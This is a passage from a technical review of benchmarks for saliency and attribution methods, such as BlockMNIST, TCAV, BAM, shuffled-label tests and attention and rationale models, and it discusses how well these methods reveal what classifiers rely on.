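The redundancy objection also applies to DiffROAR. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the top feature is $x_1$ and the bottom one is $x_2$. Both give full accuracy, so the correct attribution scores zero. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a retrained network learns the same features as the original, and that it gives no information about data in which every feature is equally informative. They therefore also built a dataset with a known answer.

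### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The order of the blocks is random.

Networks trained on these images reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blacking out the pattern left almost all their predictions unchanged. The predictions must therefore depend on the digit, so a correct saliency map should highlight it. The gradient maps of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The pattern could still shift a class score without changing the predicted class, so faint highlighting on its block might be legitimate, but the standard networks' maps highlighted it much more strongly than that.

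Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was picking up the places where digits appear in other images. They call this feature leakage, which is different from masks leaking the class. To check, they trained networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradient maps of standard networks then highlighted the digit and not the pattern. The images contain the same two blocks in both versions, so the difference must come from the varying position. Five other methods, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop, behaved like the gradient on both versions.

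A stripped-down dataset shows why. Each example has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The model

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every example correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, whichever one holds the signal. A network with a hidden layer could in principle do better, but when Shah and colleagues trained one with 10,000 hidden units, its gradients also put equal weight on all five. They prove that for an infinitely wide network of this kind, one of the solutions that separate the classes by the widest possible margin has this property.

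In these examples, the gradient correctly shows that changing any of the first five numbers would change the output. But most people read a saliency map as showing what decided a particular case, and the gradient misleads them about that. Gradient times input gives the right answer in the ten-number example because it multiplies the empty positions by zero. In BlockMNIST the second block is not empty, which may be why methods that multiply by the input also leak there.

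Redundancy and negative scores can make a good method do badly on ROAR. But feature leakage is a fault in the attributions themselves, at least under that common reading, and experiments on BlockMNIST show it without retraining. The object in a photograph can also be almost anywhere, so leakage probably explains some of the gradient's poor results on ROAR.

However, leakage does not explain why the gradient did worse than random. In the ten-number example, the five numbers with the largest gradients always include the signal. New models would reach 100 percent accuracy on those five and 50 percent on the other five, which never include it. DiffROAR would therefore be +50 points, even though the gradient leaks as badly as it can. On CIFAR-10 the score was negative, which Shah and colleagues' theory does not explain.

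## Planted captions, pasted objects and swapped backgrounds

Shah and colleagues could call the BlockMNIST maps wrong because they had made the images and could show that the predictions depended on the digit. All planted-signal tests need a similar check of what the network relies on. The check is done on the same network that the attribution method explains, so these tests avoid ROAR's problem of judging one model by training another. They can still give wrong results if the check is weak or if the scoring rewards the wrong property of a map.

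### Captions written on photographs

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; published at ICML 2018) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user defines a concept, such as "striped", by supplying example pictures. TCAV then reports the share of a class's images for which shifting a layer's activations towards that concept raises the class score. To compare TCAV with saliency maps, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained networks to name the class.

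The noise level $p$ was the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 100 percent noise, the captions were useless. Kim and colleagues trained four networks at different noise levels and then tested them on photographs without captions. A network should lose accuracy on this test if it had depended on the captions rather than learned to recognise the objects.

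Accuracy on cab images without captions was high at every noise level. The networks evidently recognised the cab from the picture even when the caption always matched the class, so planting a reliable signal does not guarantee that a network will use it. Accuracy on cucumber images without captions rose with the noise, which suggests that networks depended more on the captions when they were reliable. TCAV's scores followed both patterns.

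Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to test saliency maps. Each person saw maps from one network, trained with either no noise or 100 percent noise, and did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

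People using the maps chose the right answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. With 300 judgements, guessing would score at least that high about a quarter of the time. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer for a class and network, the other did not, so looking at both would not have helped.

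The check on reliance is incomplete, because high accuracy without captions shows only that the network can classify from the picture alone. It might still use the caption when there is one. Testing it on a cab captioned "cucumber" would have shown whether it followed the picture or the caption. This doubt disappears at 100 percent noise, where the caption cannot help the network. Even there, people who saw the cab maps did not rate the picture as significantly more important than the caption.

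The study tests the maps and their readers together, so its results don't show which of them failed. A caption fills a narrow strip, so the strip could look brighter even if the map gave the rest of the image more attribution in total. The participants had no rule for weighing a small bright area against a large dim one. TCAV avoided this problem because it produced a number for each concept, so nobody had to interpret a map.

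### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) replaced the human readers with numerical scores. Their benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 images made by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Every object appears equally often in every scene, at a random position. Yang and Kim trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

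Nobody knows exactly how important a pasted dog is to either network, but it should matter far more to the one that has to name it. Yang and Kim confirmed this by removing either the object or the scene. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 10:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
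| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

This check is better than the one in the caption experiment because it shows both what each network needs and what it can do without. Distribution shift is also a minor concern, since each network did slightly better on the unfamiliar altered images as long as they contained what it had to name.

BAM has three scores, all based on $g$, the average attribution per pixel inside a region. The model contrast score compares the two networks. If $G$ is the average of $g$ for the object over all correctly classified images, then

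$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(\text{object network}) - G(\text{scene network})$$

and a larger value is better. A method that draws the outline of the dog whatever the network does would score about zero.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. A dog pasted into a cornfield hides corn that would have helped identify the scene, so the region should get less attribution with the dog than without it. The rate is the percentage of images in which the region does get less attribution, and random regions give about 50 percent.

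The input independence rate needs no special training data. Starting from the pixels of a dog, Yang and Kim adjust a patch $\delta$ until adding it to an image $x$ leaves the network's outputs almost unchanged, although the patch still looks like a dog. Attribution in that region should then hardly change either. The rate is the percentage of images for which

$$\frac{|g(x+\delta) - g(x)|}{g(x)} < 0.1$$

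They chose the 10 percent threshold by eye, as roughly the point where a viewer could see the difference.

TCAV had the highest model contrast score, with Grad-CAM close behind. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is also an author of BAM. Guided Backprop's maps barely changed between networks, and the edges of the dog stayed visible even when the dog was irrelevant to the task. On the other two scores, which do not apply to TCAV, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient produced the fewest false positives (high attributions for unimportant features). Most of the other methods gave the ineffective dog patch much higher attributions in over 80 percent of images.

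That last figure depends partly on Yang and Kim's choice to score only positive attributions. Suppose a model computes $f = x_1 - x_2$ and a patch raises both pixels from 1 to 6. The output stays at 0. Gradient times input changes from 1 and −1 to 6 and −6, which correctly reflects two larger contributions that still cancel. If the negative score is discarded, the region's attribution appears to grow sixfold. The gradient passes the test because it is 1 and −1 both times. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the input, so it can show the same effect. Yang and Kim's result is still a fair warning about maps that show only positive scores, since a viewer would see a bright dog and conclude that it had influenced the output.

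The input independence rate also favors insensitive methods. A method that gave every pixel the same score would reach 100 percent, but its model contrast score would be zero. The plain gradient did well on both false-positive scores but had low model contrast, perhaps because its speckle averages to a similar value in any region. Grad-CAM is the only pixel-based method that did well on all three scores. Yang and Kim advise choosing a method by the score that matters most for the application.

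### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In BAM the planted object is usually a distraction. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) instead planted a signal they wanted the network to use. They placed every bird on a blue sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network reached 97 percent accuracy on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals. The background was therefore enough for the network to make its predictions, though Zhou and colleagues object that it may also have used other features.

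They compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two masks. The strict mask is white on the background and black on the animal. The looser one multiplies the strict mask by the map that the same method produces for the background without an animal. Their measure, structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures, and identical pictures score 1. These are the averages over 190 images for eight of the methods:

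| Method | Strict mask | Looser mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the looser mask, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can reveal this kind of fault. That seems right for a signal that fills most of the picture, but the scores are weaker evidence than they look. The looser mask is built from the method's own output, so a method can score well even if its map of the background is nonsense, as long as that map stays the same when an animal covers part of the background and the animal stays dark. The only baseline they give is the similarity of random noise, which is practically zero. A network trained on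 ordinary photographs would have been a more useful baseline, since its maps might also have resembled the masks to some degree.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had beaten every other method in ROAR, have the two lowest scores on the strict mask and the two highest on the looser one, probably because of brightness. Here SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of the finished SmoothGrad map, whereas Hooker and colleagues averaged the squares of the noisy maps. Squaring keeps the pixels in the same order by size, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it turns a 0.2 into a 0.04, so most of the map goes dark. A dark map is much less similar to a white background than to another dark map. Structural similarity therefore gives SmoothGrad and its square very different scores on the strict mask, while a deletion test that ranked pixels by size would not distinguish them.

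Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether people could use the maps to reject a faulty model. For this they trained a different network, a ResNet-50 that recognises ten breeds of dog, with each breed on its own background (beagles in a canyon, pugs on a road). The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready to sell. The average ratings were:

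| Maps shown | Normal model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The background model received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected other faulty models, such as one trained on random labels, much more firmly, and said wrong predictions were their main reason. The background model made few wrong predictions because the test photographs had the same matching backgrounds as the training ones.

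Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as uncertain, which is fair for the ratings as a whole, but the ratings differed greatly between methods. People who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the background model at least one and a half points lower than the normal one, while those who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated it slightly higher. Yet Integrated Gradients had the best score of all 15 methods on the strict mask, so a good match with the mask did not make a map useful to people. This comparison is loose because the two experiments used different networks. Also, no group rated the model without maps, so some of the suspicion may have come from the odd look of dogs pasted onto canyons and roads.

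### Varying the strength of the signal

A method that always highlights a conspicuous object or label would pass any test in which the network relies on that object or label. Graded planting detects such a method by training networks with planted signals of different strengths and checking whether the attributions change with the signal strength.

Yang and Kim did this with what they call commonality, $k$, the share of scene classes whose images all contain a pasted dog. At $k = 0.1$, only bamboo forests have dogs, so a dog identifies the class. At $k = 1$, every scene has one and it identifies nothing. In general, seeing a dog provides $\log_2(1/k)$ bits of information about the scene, which falls from 3.3 bits at $k = 0.1$ to 1 bit at $k = 0.5$ and 0 at $k = 1$. They trained ten networks and measured each one's accuracy on bamboo forests, in percent, with and without the dog:

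| $k$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dog | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Without dog | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Grad-CAM and TCAV followed the drop in accuracy closely, while the other methods' attributions changed much less. The drop looks more like a single step than the general decrease with rising $k$ that Yang and Kim describe. Removing the dog lowers accuracy by between 14 and 21 points up to $k = 0.6$ and by almost nothing after that. A method that could only distinguish the first six networks from the last four would have a correlation of 0.97 with these drops. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM and TCAV can detect whether a network relies on the dog, but it hardly tests whether they can measure how much. It also shows why experimenters have to measure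 reliance and not infer it from the strength of the signal they planted.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, used a finer scale in October 2026. They added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0 and 100 percent of each class's training images in steps of ten, and trained a network at each rate $s$. Their measure of reliance is the accuracy gap

$$\Delta(s) = \text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy with blocks at rate } s$$

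which starts near zero and becomes more negative as the network comes to depend on the block.

They were testing methods that score whole concepts, such as "smiling", and not pixels. Their own method, also called Hide and Seek, covers the part of an image that shows a concept and measures the change in the output. As a network turns to the coloured block, the real concepts should matter less, so their average attribution should fall. For Hide and Seek, attribution and reliance on real concepts had a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither of them statistically significant. Three versions of another concept method, PCBM, had correlations between −0.84 and 0.71, and none was positive on both datasets. (The paper gives the number of rates as both 4 and 11, but the reported significance levels fit 11.)

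TCAV came first in BAM's graded test and did badly in this one, but the tests differ. BAM checks the score for the planted dog itself, while Tokas and colleagues average the scores of 26 or 103 real concepts and never check whether a method finds the block. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get when both quantities move steadily in one direction. For instance, $s$ and $s^2$ have a correlation of 0.96 over these 11 rates. TCAV's failure to show even a consistent trend is therefore more informative than Hide and Seek's success, particularly because Hide and Seek measures attribution much as an experimenter would measure reliance.

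*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also runs a graded test, this time on pixel maps. It varies the share of training images with a watermark and uses layer-wise relevance propagation to rank the watermark against other parts of the picture, such as eyes. The watermark stood out once about 15 percent of the images had it, long before the problem showed up in accuracy. This could be a real advantage of attribution, since a watermark can shift a network's scores well before it changes any predictions, or it could be a false alarm. Measuring how much the class score changes when the watermark is added would show which.

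*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a stricter check on reliance, which the caption experiment lacked. It puts a patch associated with dogs on pictures of ships and counts how many the network classifies as dogs. As the patch became more common in training, both these errors and the share of attribution inside the patch increased.

How much a model relies on a signal can also differ from how much attribution the signal receives. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured patch, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image. The planted signal agreed with the label 50, 80 or 95 percent of the time. They measured reliance both by assigning the signals at random in the test images and by comparing accuracy on the clothing alone with accuracy on the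 planted signal alone.

They then tried to stop the networks from using the shortcut. Training a network to produce maps that highlight the clothing raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with randomly assigned signals by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. A map that highlights the right object is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped using a shortcut, at least if its developers trained it to produce such maps.

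### From pasted images to natural ones

Yang and Kim concede that a method that does well on BAM may be wrong about real photographs. They argue that the benchmark is still useful because a method that fails such an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

A method that does well on one test can do badly on another. The plain gradient was among the best methods in BAM at avoiding false positives, yet its signed version did worse than random deletion in ROAR on three collections of real photographs. Even among planted signals, success on an easy version does not predict success on a harder one. In BlockMNIST, the gradient passed only when the digit stayed in one place. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) varies this difficulty by including some networks that rely entirely on a planted feature and others that use it only under certain conditions. Networks probably use natural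 shortcuts more often in the second way.

An example in a recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), shows how little a very easy test can settle. A network learns that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On images with the square, the brightest point of the map lies inside it 96 percent of the time for the gradient and 100 percent for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point lies where the square would have been 56 and 92 percent of the time, respectively. The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector. This may be right, since the network could treat the square's absence as evidence against "automobile", but a map that tended to highlight the corner regardless of the image would get the same result.

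The argument that failure on pasted images carries over to natural ones is stronger, but it assumes that pasted images differ from natural ones only in being easier. A pasted dog also has a sharp cut-out edge and may be lit from the wrong side, and a method that responds to such edges could do worse on BAM than on photographs. BAM's results also do not fit a single scale of difficulty, since the gradient does well on two of BAM's three scores and badly on the third.

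Failures are most convincing when a test without pasted objects finds the same fault. The best example is Guided Backprop, whose maps of ordinary photographs changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the higher layers of a trained network, consistent with its behaviour in BAM. The case against Integrated Gradients is weaker because it depends more on the ineffective dog patch and on the decision to discard negative scores.

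Rankings of attribution methods carry over to new settings less well than failures do. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compares methods across many combinations of datasets, networks and evaluation procedures, and finds that their ranking can change greatly from one combination to another. The ranking was stable only between stages of the same training run. If rankings do not transfer between ordinary datasets, there is little reason to expect the ranking from one set of pasted images to hold for X-rays.

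More natural data would help, but it would make the right answer less certain. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead places simple shapes on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using different pages for training and testing. The background therefore cannot help the network, so it is safe to assume that the network uses the shape. This design also removes the link between objects and their usual surroundings, which is common in real photographs and is something people hope attribution will reveal. People who search real data for such links also do not know what they are looking for, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested explanations in this situation.

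## Forcing a model to use the planted signal

A network can learn to classify images without using the background, even when the background predicts the label perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues treated the sky and the bamboo as the regions an attribution map should highlight for their bird-and-dog network, because the network could classify the backgrounds without the animals. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well both on backgrounds without animals and on animals without backgrounds. A map that highlights either the dog or the bamboo might therefore be right.

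BAM, the benchmark of objects pasted into scenes, avoided this problem because the pasted object could not help a network name the scene. Zhou and colleagues (AAAI 2022) got the same separation from ordinary photographs by changing the labels until the original photographs were useless, or nearly useless, for predicting them.

### Shuffling the labels

With photographs of two species, the procedure is:

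1. Choose a number $r$ between 0.5 and 1. Let each image keep its label with probability $r$, and otherwise give it the other label.
2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for instance by stamping a watermark on every image that now has the positive label.
3. Train a network on the result, and measure its accuracy on test images relabelled and altered in the same way.
4. Compare this accuracy with $p^*$, the best that any network could achieve without the manipulation. A network that does better must be using the manipulation.
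5. Run the attribution method on the network and measure how much of the attribution falls where the manipulation could appear.

The value of $p^*$ follows from the first step. Suppose a network ignores the manipulation and names the original species correctly in a fraction $a$ of the images. It matches the new label when it is right about the species and the label stayed the same, or when it is wrong and the label changed:

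$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)(1-a) \le r$$

So $p^* = r$. With $r = 0.8$, a network that identifies 90 percent of the animals correctly matches 74 percent of the new labels, and a perfect one matches 80 percent. With $r = 0.5$, both match half. Memorising the training images doesn't help, since the test images have their own shuffled labels.

A network could still beat $p^*$ on a small test set by luck. The probability that a network with a true accuracy of $p^*$ gets at least $k$ of $N$ test images right is

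$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

An accuracy of 95 percent on 200 test images means 190 correct answers. With $p^* = 0.5$, the probability of getting at least 190 right by chance is about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$. With $p^* = 0.9$ it is 0.8 percent, which is still fairly strong evidence that the network uses the manipulation, but it might do so only for a few images and recognise the species in the rest. Random labels, with $r = 0.5$, therefore give the clearest test.

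### Where the attribution should fall

If the watermark appears in the corner of every positive image and no negative one, a network can recognise a negative image by its empty corner. The corner is then the correct region for an attribution method to highlight in both classes, even though the negative images have no watermark.

With two watermarks, it is harder to tell which part of the image the network uses. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top left and negative images have one at the bottom right. A network can reach full accuracy by using only the top left, only the bottom right, or both, and its accuracy doesn't show which. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution in either place as correct. They call the combined area the joint effective region, and it must include every pixel the manipulation could have changed under either label.

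Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that a network trained on designed data may not use all the features its designers meant it to use. This matters little here, because a network that uses only one letter of the watermark is still using information inside the region.

The score is the attribution share. If $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the region,

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

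For example, an image might have six pixels with scores of 0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.05, 0.05 and 0, where the first two pixels form the region. The absolute scores add up to 0.8 inside the region and 1.0 across the whole image, so the region's share is 80 percent. Without the absolute values, the positive and negative scores inside the region would partly cancel.

The region covers a third of the image, so a map of random scores would place a third of its attribution there on average. An attribution share therefore means little unless the region's size is known. A share of 50 percent would be excellent for a small corner stamp, but no better than chance if the manipulation could appear anywhere in half the image.

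### Results on photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 20 for each of five manipulations: blurring, brightness changes, hue shifts, added noise and watermarks. They explained the predictions with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The networks were over 95 percent accurate on labels that could not be predicted from the original photographs, so a good method should have assigned close to 100 percent of its attribution to the manipulated features.

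None of the five methods consistently came near the ideal. SHAP did best, but its share averaged only 69 percent where the region covered 40 percent of the image. That is about halfway between the 40 percent that random scores would have given and the ideal. The university's own account, MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, reports that most methods barely reached a random baseline, which it puts at 50 percent, and that some did worse in some cases.

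All the methods were better at finding a manipulation than at showing that its absence mattered. LIME, which hides parts of the image, illustrates why. The output changes a lot when LIME hides a watermark, but hiding an empty corner does not add one, so the output may hardly change and the corner gets a low score. In the X-ray example, a network might classify a patient as healthy because the cancer centre's timestamp is missing. LIME would probably highlight something else, and a doctor might mistake that for the reason.

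A target of 100 percent may be too strict, because accuracy above $p^*$ proves that the network uses the manipulation, but not that it uses nothing else. Zhou and colleagues reply that features outside the region can account for at most the 5 percent of predictions that are wrong, and that users mainly need to know where the other 95 percent comes from.

This answer is good about information but weaker about influence. A network can detect a change in brightness inside the region by subtracting the brightness outside it. The outside pixels then act as suppressor variables, like the uninformative features in the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues. If each part counts as one feature, the gradients are 1 and −1 and the attribution share is 50 percent, which accurately describes this network. The objection applies most naturally to brightness and hue. A network can recognise a watermark,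 and probably noise or blurring, from a small patch without comparing it with the rest of the image, so low shares for these manipulations are harder to excuse.

### Training progress and visibility

Two further experiments each varied one factor. In the first, Zhou and colleagues saved each network at several points during training. With random labels, accuracy can rise only if the network learns to use the manipulation, so the attribution share should rise too. SHAP's share rose clearly for watermarks. For the other methods and manipulations, the increase was slight or hidden by noise.

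The second experiment varied the visibility of the manipulation, for instance through the font size of the watermark. The five networks in each group had the same type of manipulation in the same region, each at a different level of visibility. A good method should give similar shares at every level, as long as every network uses the manipulation. SHAP's share for watermarks rose with their visibility, while the other combinations showed no consistent trend. SHAP is therefore least useful for the less visible watermarks, where people most need an attribution method, since anyone can see a large watermark without one.

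It also raises the suspicion that SHAP does well on watermarks partly because they are conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Feature salience*, using networks that tell cats from dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in one dataset, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The watermark helped predict the animal only in the first dataset, and the networks trained on that dataset evidently used it. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Networks trained on the second dataset scored 0.89 either way.

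The maps for the two kinds of network were nearly the same. Pixels in the watermarked area had about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever of the three datasets the network had trained on. For Gradient SHAP, one of the five methods in the study, the presence of the watermark explained 63 percent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a clue or noise in training explained 2 percent. An edge filter that never used the network gave similar results.

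Clark and colleagues then inverted the colour coding, so that dark pixels had the high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. So Gradient SHAP was responding largely to the size of the pixel values.

Clark and colleagues measured the ratio of a region's attribution share to its share of the image. For SHAP in the earlier study, this ratio is 69/40, or about 1.7, which on its own is no higher than the ratio for watermarks that were useless to the network. The comparison is rough because the regions differ in size and Gradient SHAP is only one of several ways to estimate Shapley values. The experiment on training progress is better evidence for SHAP. The watermarks were as conspicuous at the start of training as at the end, so their visibility cannot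 explain why their attribution share rose as the network learned to use them.

### When the photograph also predicts the label

Most real networks that take a shortcut also use some of the features they should, unlike a network that has learned only to spot watermarks in randomly labelled photographs. To get closer to the real case, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which made the original photograph a more reliable guide to the label. They trained 120 networks, one for each combination of the six values of $r$, five manipulations and four pairs of species (two similar and two distinct).

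No single answer is correct once both sources are useful, though the share of the manipulated region should fall as $r$ rises. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value to work out how far it may fall. They treat the manipulated features $M$ and the original features $O$ as two players, and the payoff $A$ is the accuracy that the classifier reaches with whichever features are present. Averaged over the two orders in which the players can join, the value of the manipulation is

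$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[A(M) - A(\varnothing) + A(M \cup O) - A(O)\big]$$

With no features, accuracy is 0.5. With the manipulation, alone or together with the photograph, it is the classifier's full accuracy $p$. With the photograph alone, it is at most $r$. Together the two players gain $p - 0.5$, so as a fraction of the total

$$\frac{v(M)}{v(M) + v(O)} \ge \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

which for a perfect classifier is $1.5 - r$. The manipulated region should therefore have the whole attribution at $r = 0.5$, at least 70 percent at $r = 0.8$ and at least half at $r = 1$.

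All 120 networks were over 95 percent accurate. SHAP's share for watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose. The gradient also followed the predicted range for watermarks, but only on watermarked images. The other manipulations showed no such pattern, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Zhou and colleagues had expected lower shares for the distinct species, because a network can use the photograph more easily there, but they saw no clear difference.

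The bound becomes less convincing as $r$ approaches 1. It assumes that the classifier would be just as accurate with the manipulation alone, but this isn't guaranteed at $r = 1$, where the labels are the original ones and a network could make no use of the watermark. A faithful map of that network would give the watermark none of the attribution, but the bound requires at least half. Zhou and colleagues found the same uncertainty in the bird-and-dog data. Failures at low values of $r$ are therefore stronger evidence than failures at high ones.

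### Attention on words that decide the label

The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, a model could predict them only from the articles.

They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, with an attention layer. The network reads the review in both directions and produces a vector $h_i$ for each word. It then computes a weight $a_i$ for each vector, and classifies the review from the weighted sum

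$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

Many researchers treat these attention weights as attribution scores, though others dispute this. The network was over 97 percent accurate here, so if the weights showed which words it relied on, nearly all the attention should have been on the articles. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention, only slightly more than an even spread would have given them.

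The network's design may explain this, because each vector $h_i$ summarises the words around position $i$ as well as the word itself. The vector for "beer" in "the beer" can therefore encode the article "the", and a network that attends to "beer" may be using the article indirectly. The weights would then correctly show which vectors the last layer used, but a reader who took them to show which words mattered would be wrong.

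A harder version of the task included decoys. Zhou and colleagues split each review in the middle and let the articles reveal the label in only one half. In the other half, they replaced all the articles with one picked at random. In the first network they trained with the informative articles in the first half, attention fell only on those articles, as hoped, but this pattern did not hold up when they trained ten more networks on each dataset. The table gives the average percentage of attention over 11 runs, with the standard deviation, and the percentage of words in brackets.

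| Where the informative articles are | Informative articles | Decoy articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3 ± 2.4 (7.9) | none |
| First half | 15.9 ± 25.7 (4.1) | 5.9 ± 4.0 (3.8) |
| Second half | 12.0 ± 8.4 (3.8) | 12.6 ± 9.3 (4.1) |

The attention in the middle row averages 15.9 with a standard deviation of 25.7, so one or two runs, probably including the first, seem to account for most of it. Someone who trained only one network might have concluded that attention works perfectly. When the informative articles were in the second half, the decoys got slightly more attention than the words that decided the label.

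These results are much worse than those of Madsen and colleagues, whose Recursive ROAR test ranked attention first among the methods for their recurrent network on several datasets. Madsen and colleagues used natural text to test whether attention finds words that are useful to a newly trained network, often words like "great", while Zhou and colleagues tested whether it finds the words that the network being explained must have used. Their result shows that attention can fail badly at the second task, though articles are unusual words to plant and the network might give other signals more attention.

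### Rationale models

A rationale model is designed to produce an explanation along with its prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced a design in which a selector reads the whole text and picks out some of the words, called the rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selector is trained without labels for which words are right. On beer reviews, the original model's selections agreed with human annotations 96 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for an attention model. Because people made the annotations, this agreement is evidence of plausibility.

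Zhou and colleagues trained this version, which uses reinforcement learning, and a later one that replaces the yes-or-no selection of each word with a continuous approximation. They set the target share of words to select at 7 to 15 percent and measured precision, the fraction of selected words that are informative, and recall, the fraction of informative words that are selected. Because articles make up 7.9 percent of the text, even a perfect selector can reach at most 53 percent precision when it must select 15 percent of the words, and at most 89 percent recall when it can select only 7 percent.

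On the simple task, both versions came close to these limits, except that at the lowest rate the continuous version tended to select the first few words of every review, which still included some articles. The contrast with attention makes sense because the predictor in a rationale model receives only the selected words. With random labels, it would normally do no better than chance if the rationale contained no articles.

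Both versions selected articles almost exclusively, but they included decoys and left out some informative articles, so their precision was well below the best possible. The version trained with reinforcement learning did worse, perhaps because such training is known to be difficult. Zhou and colleagues consider a decoy more misleading than an arbitrary extra word, because a reader who sees it in the rationale will assume that it influenced the prediction. The design guarantees that the prediction depends on the selected words, but some of those words can be useless.

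The guarantee can also fail because the selector has read the entire text. It could work out the label itself and pass it on through its choice of words, much as the position of a selected background pixel revealed the digit in the work of Jethani and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues did not see such hidden signalling in their own experiments, but Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), from the same group, argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that models with such selectors are less interpretable than people expect. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector can create a correlation between the selected words and the label even where the original data have none.

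### Rehearsing a method before relying on it

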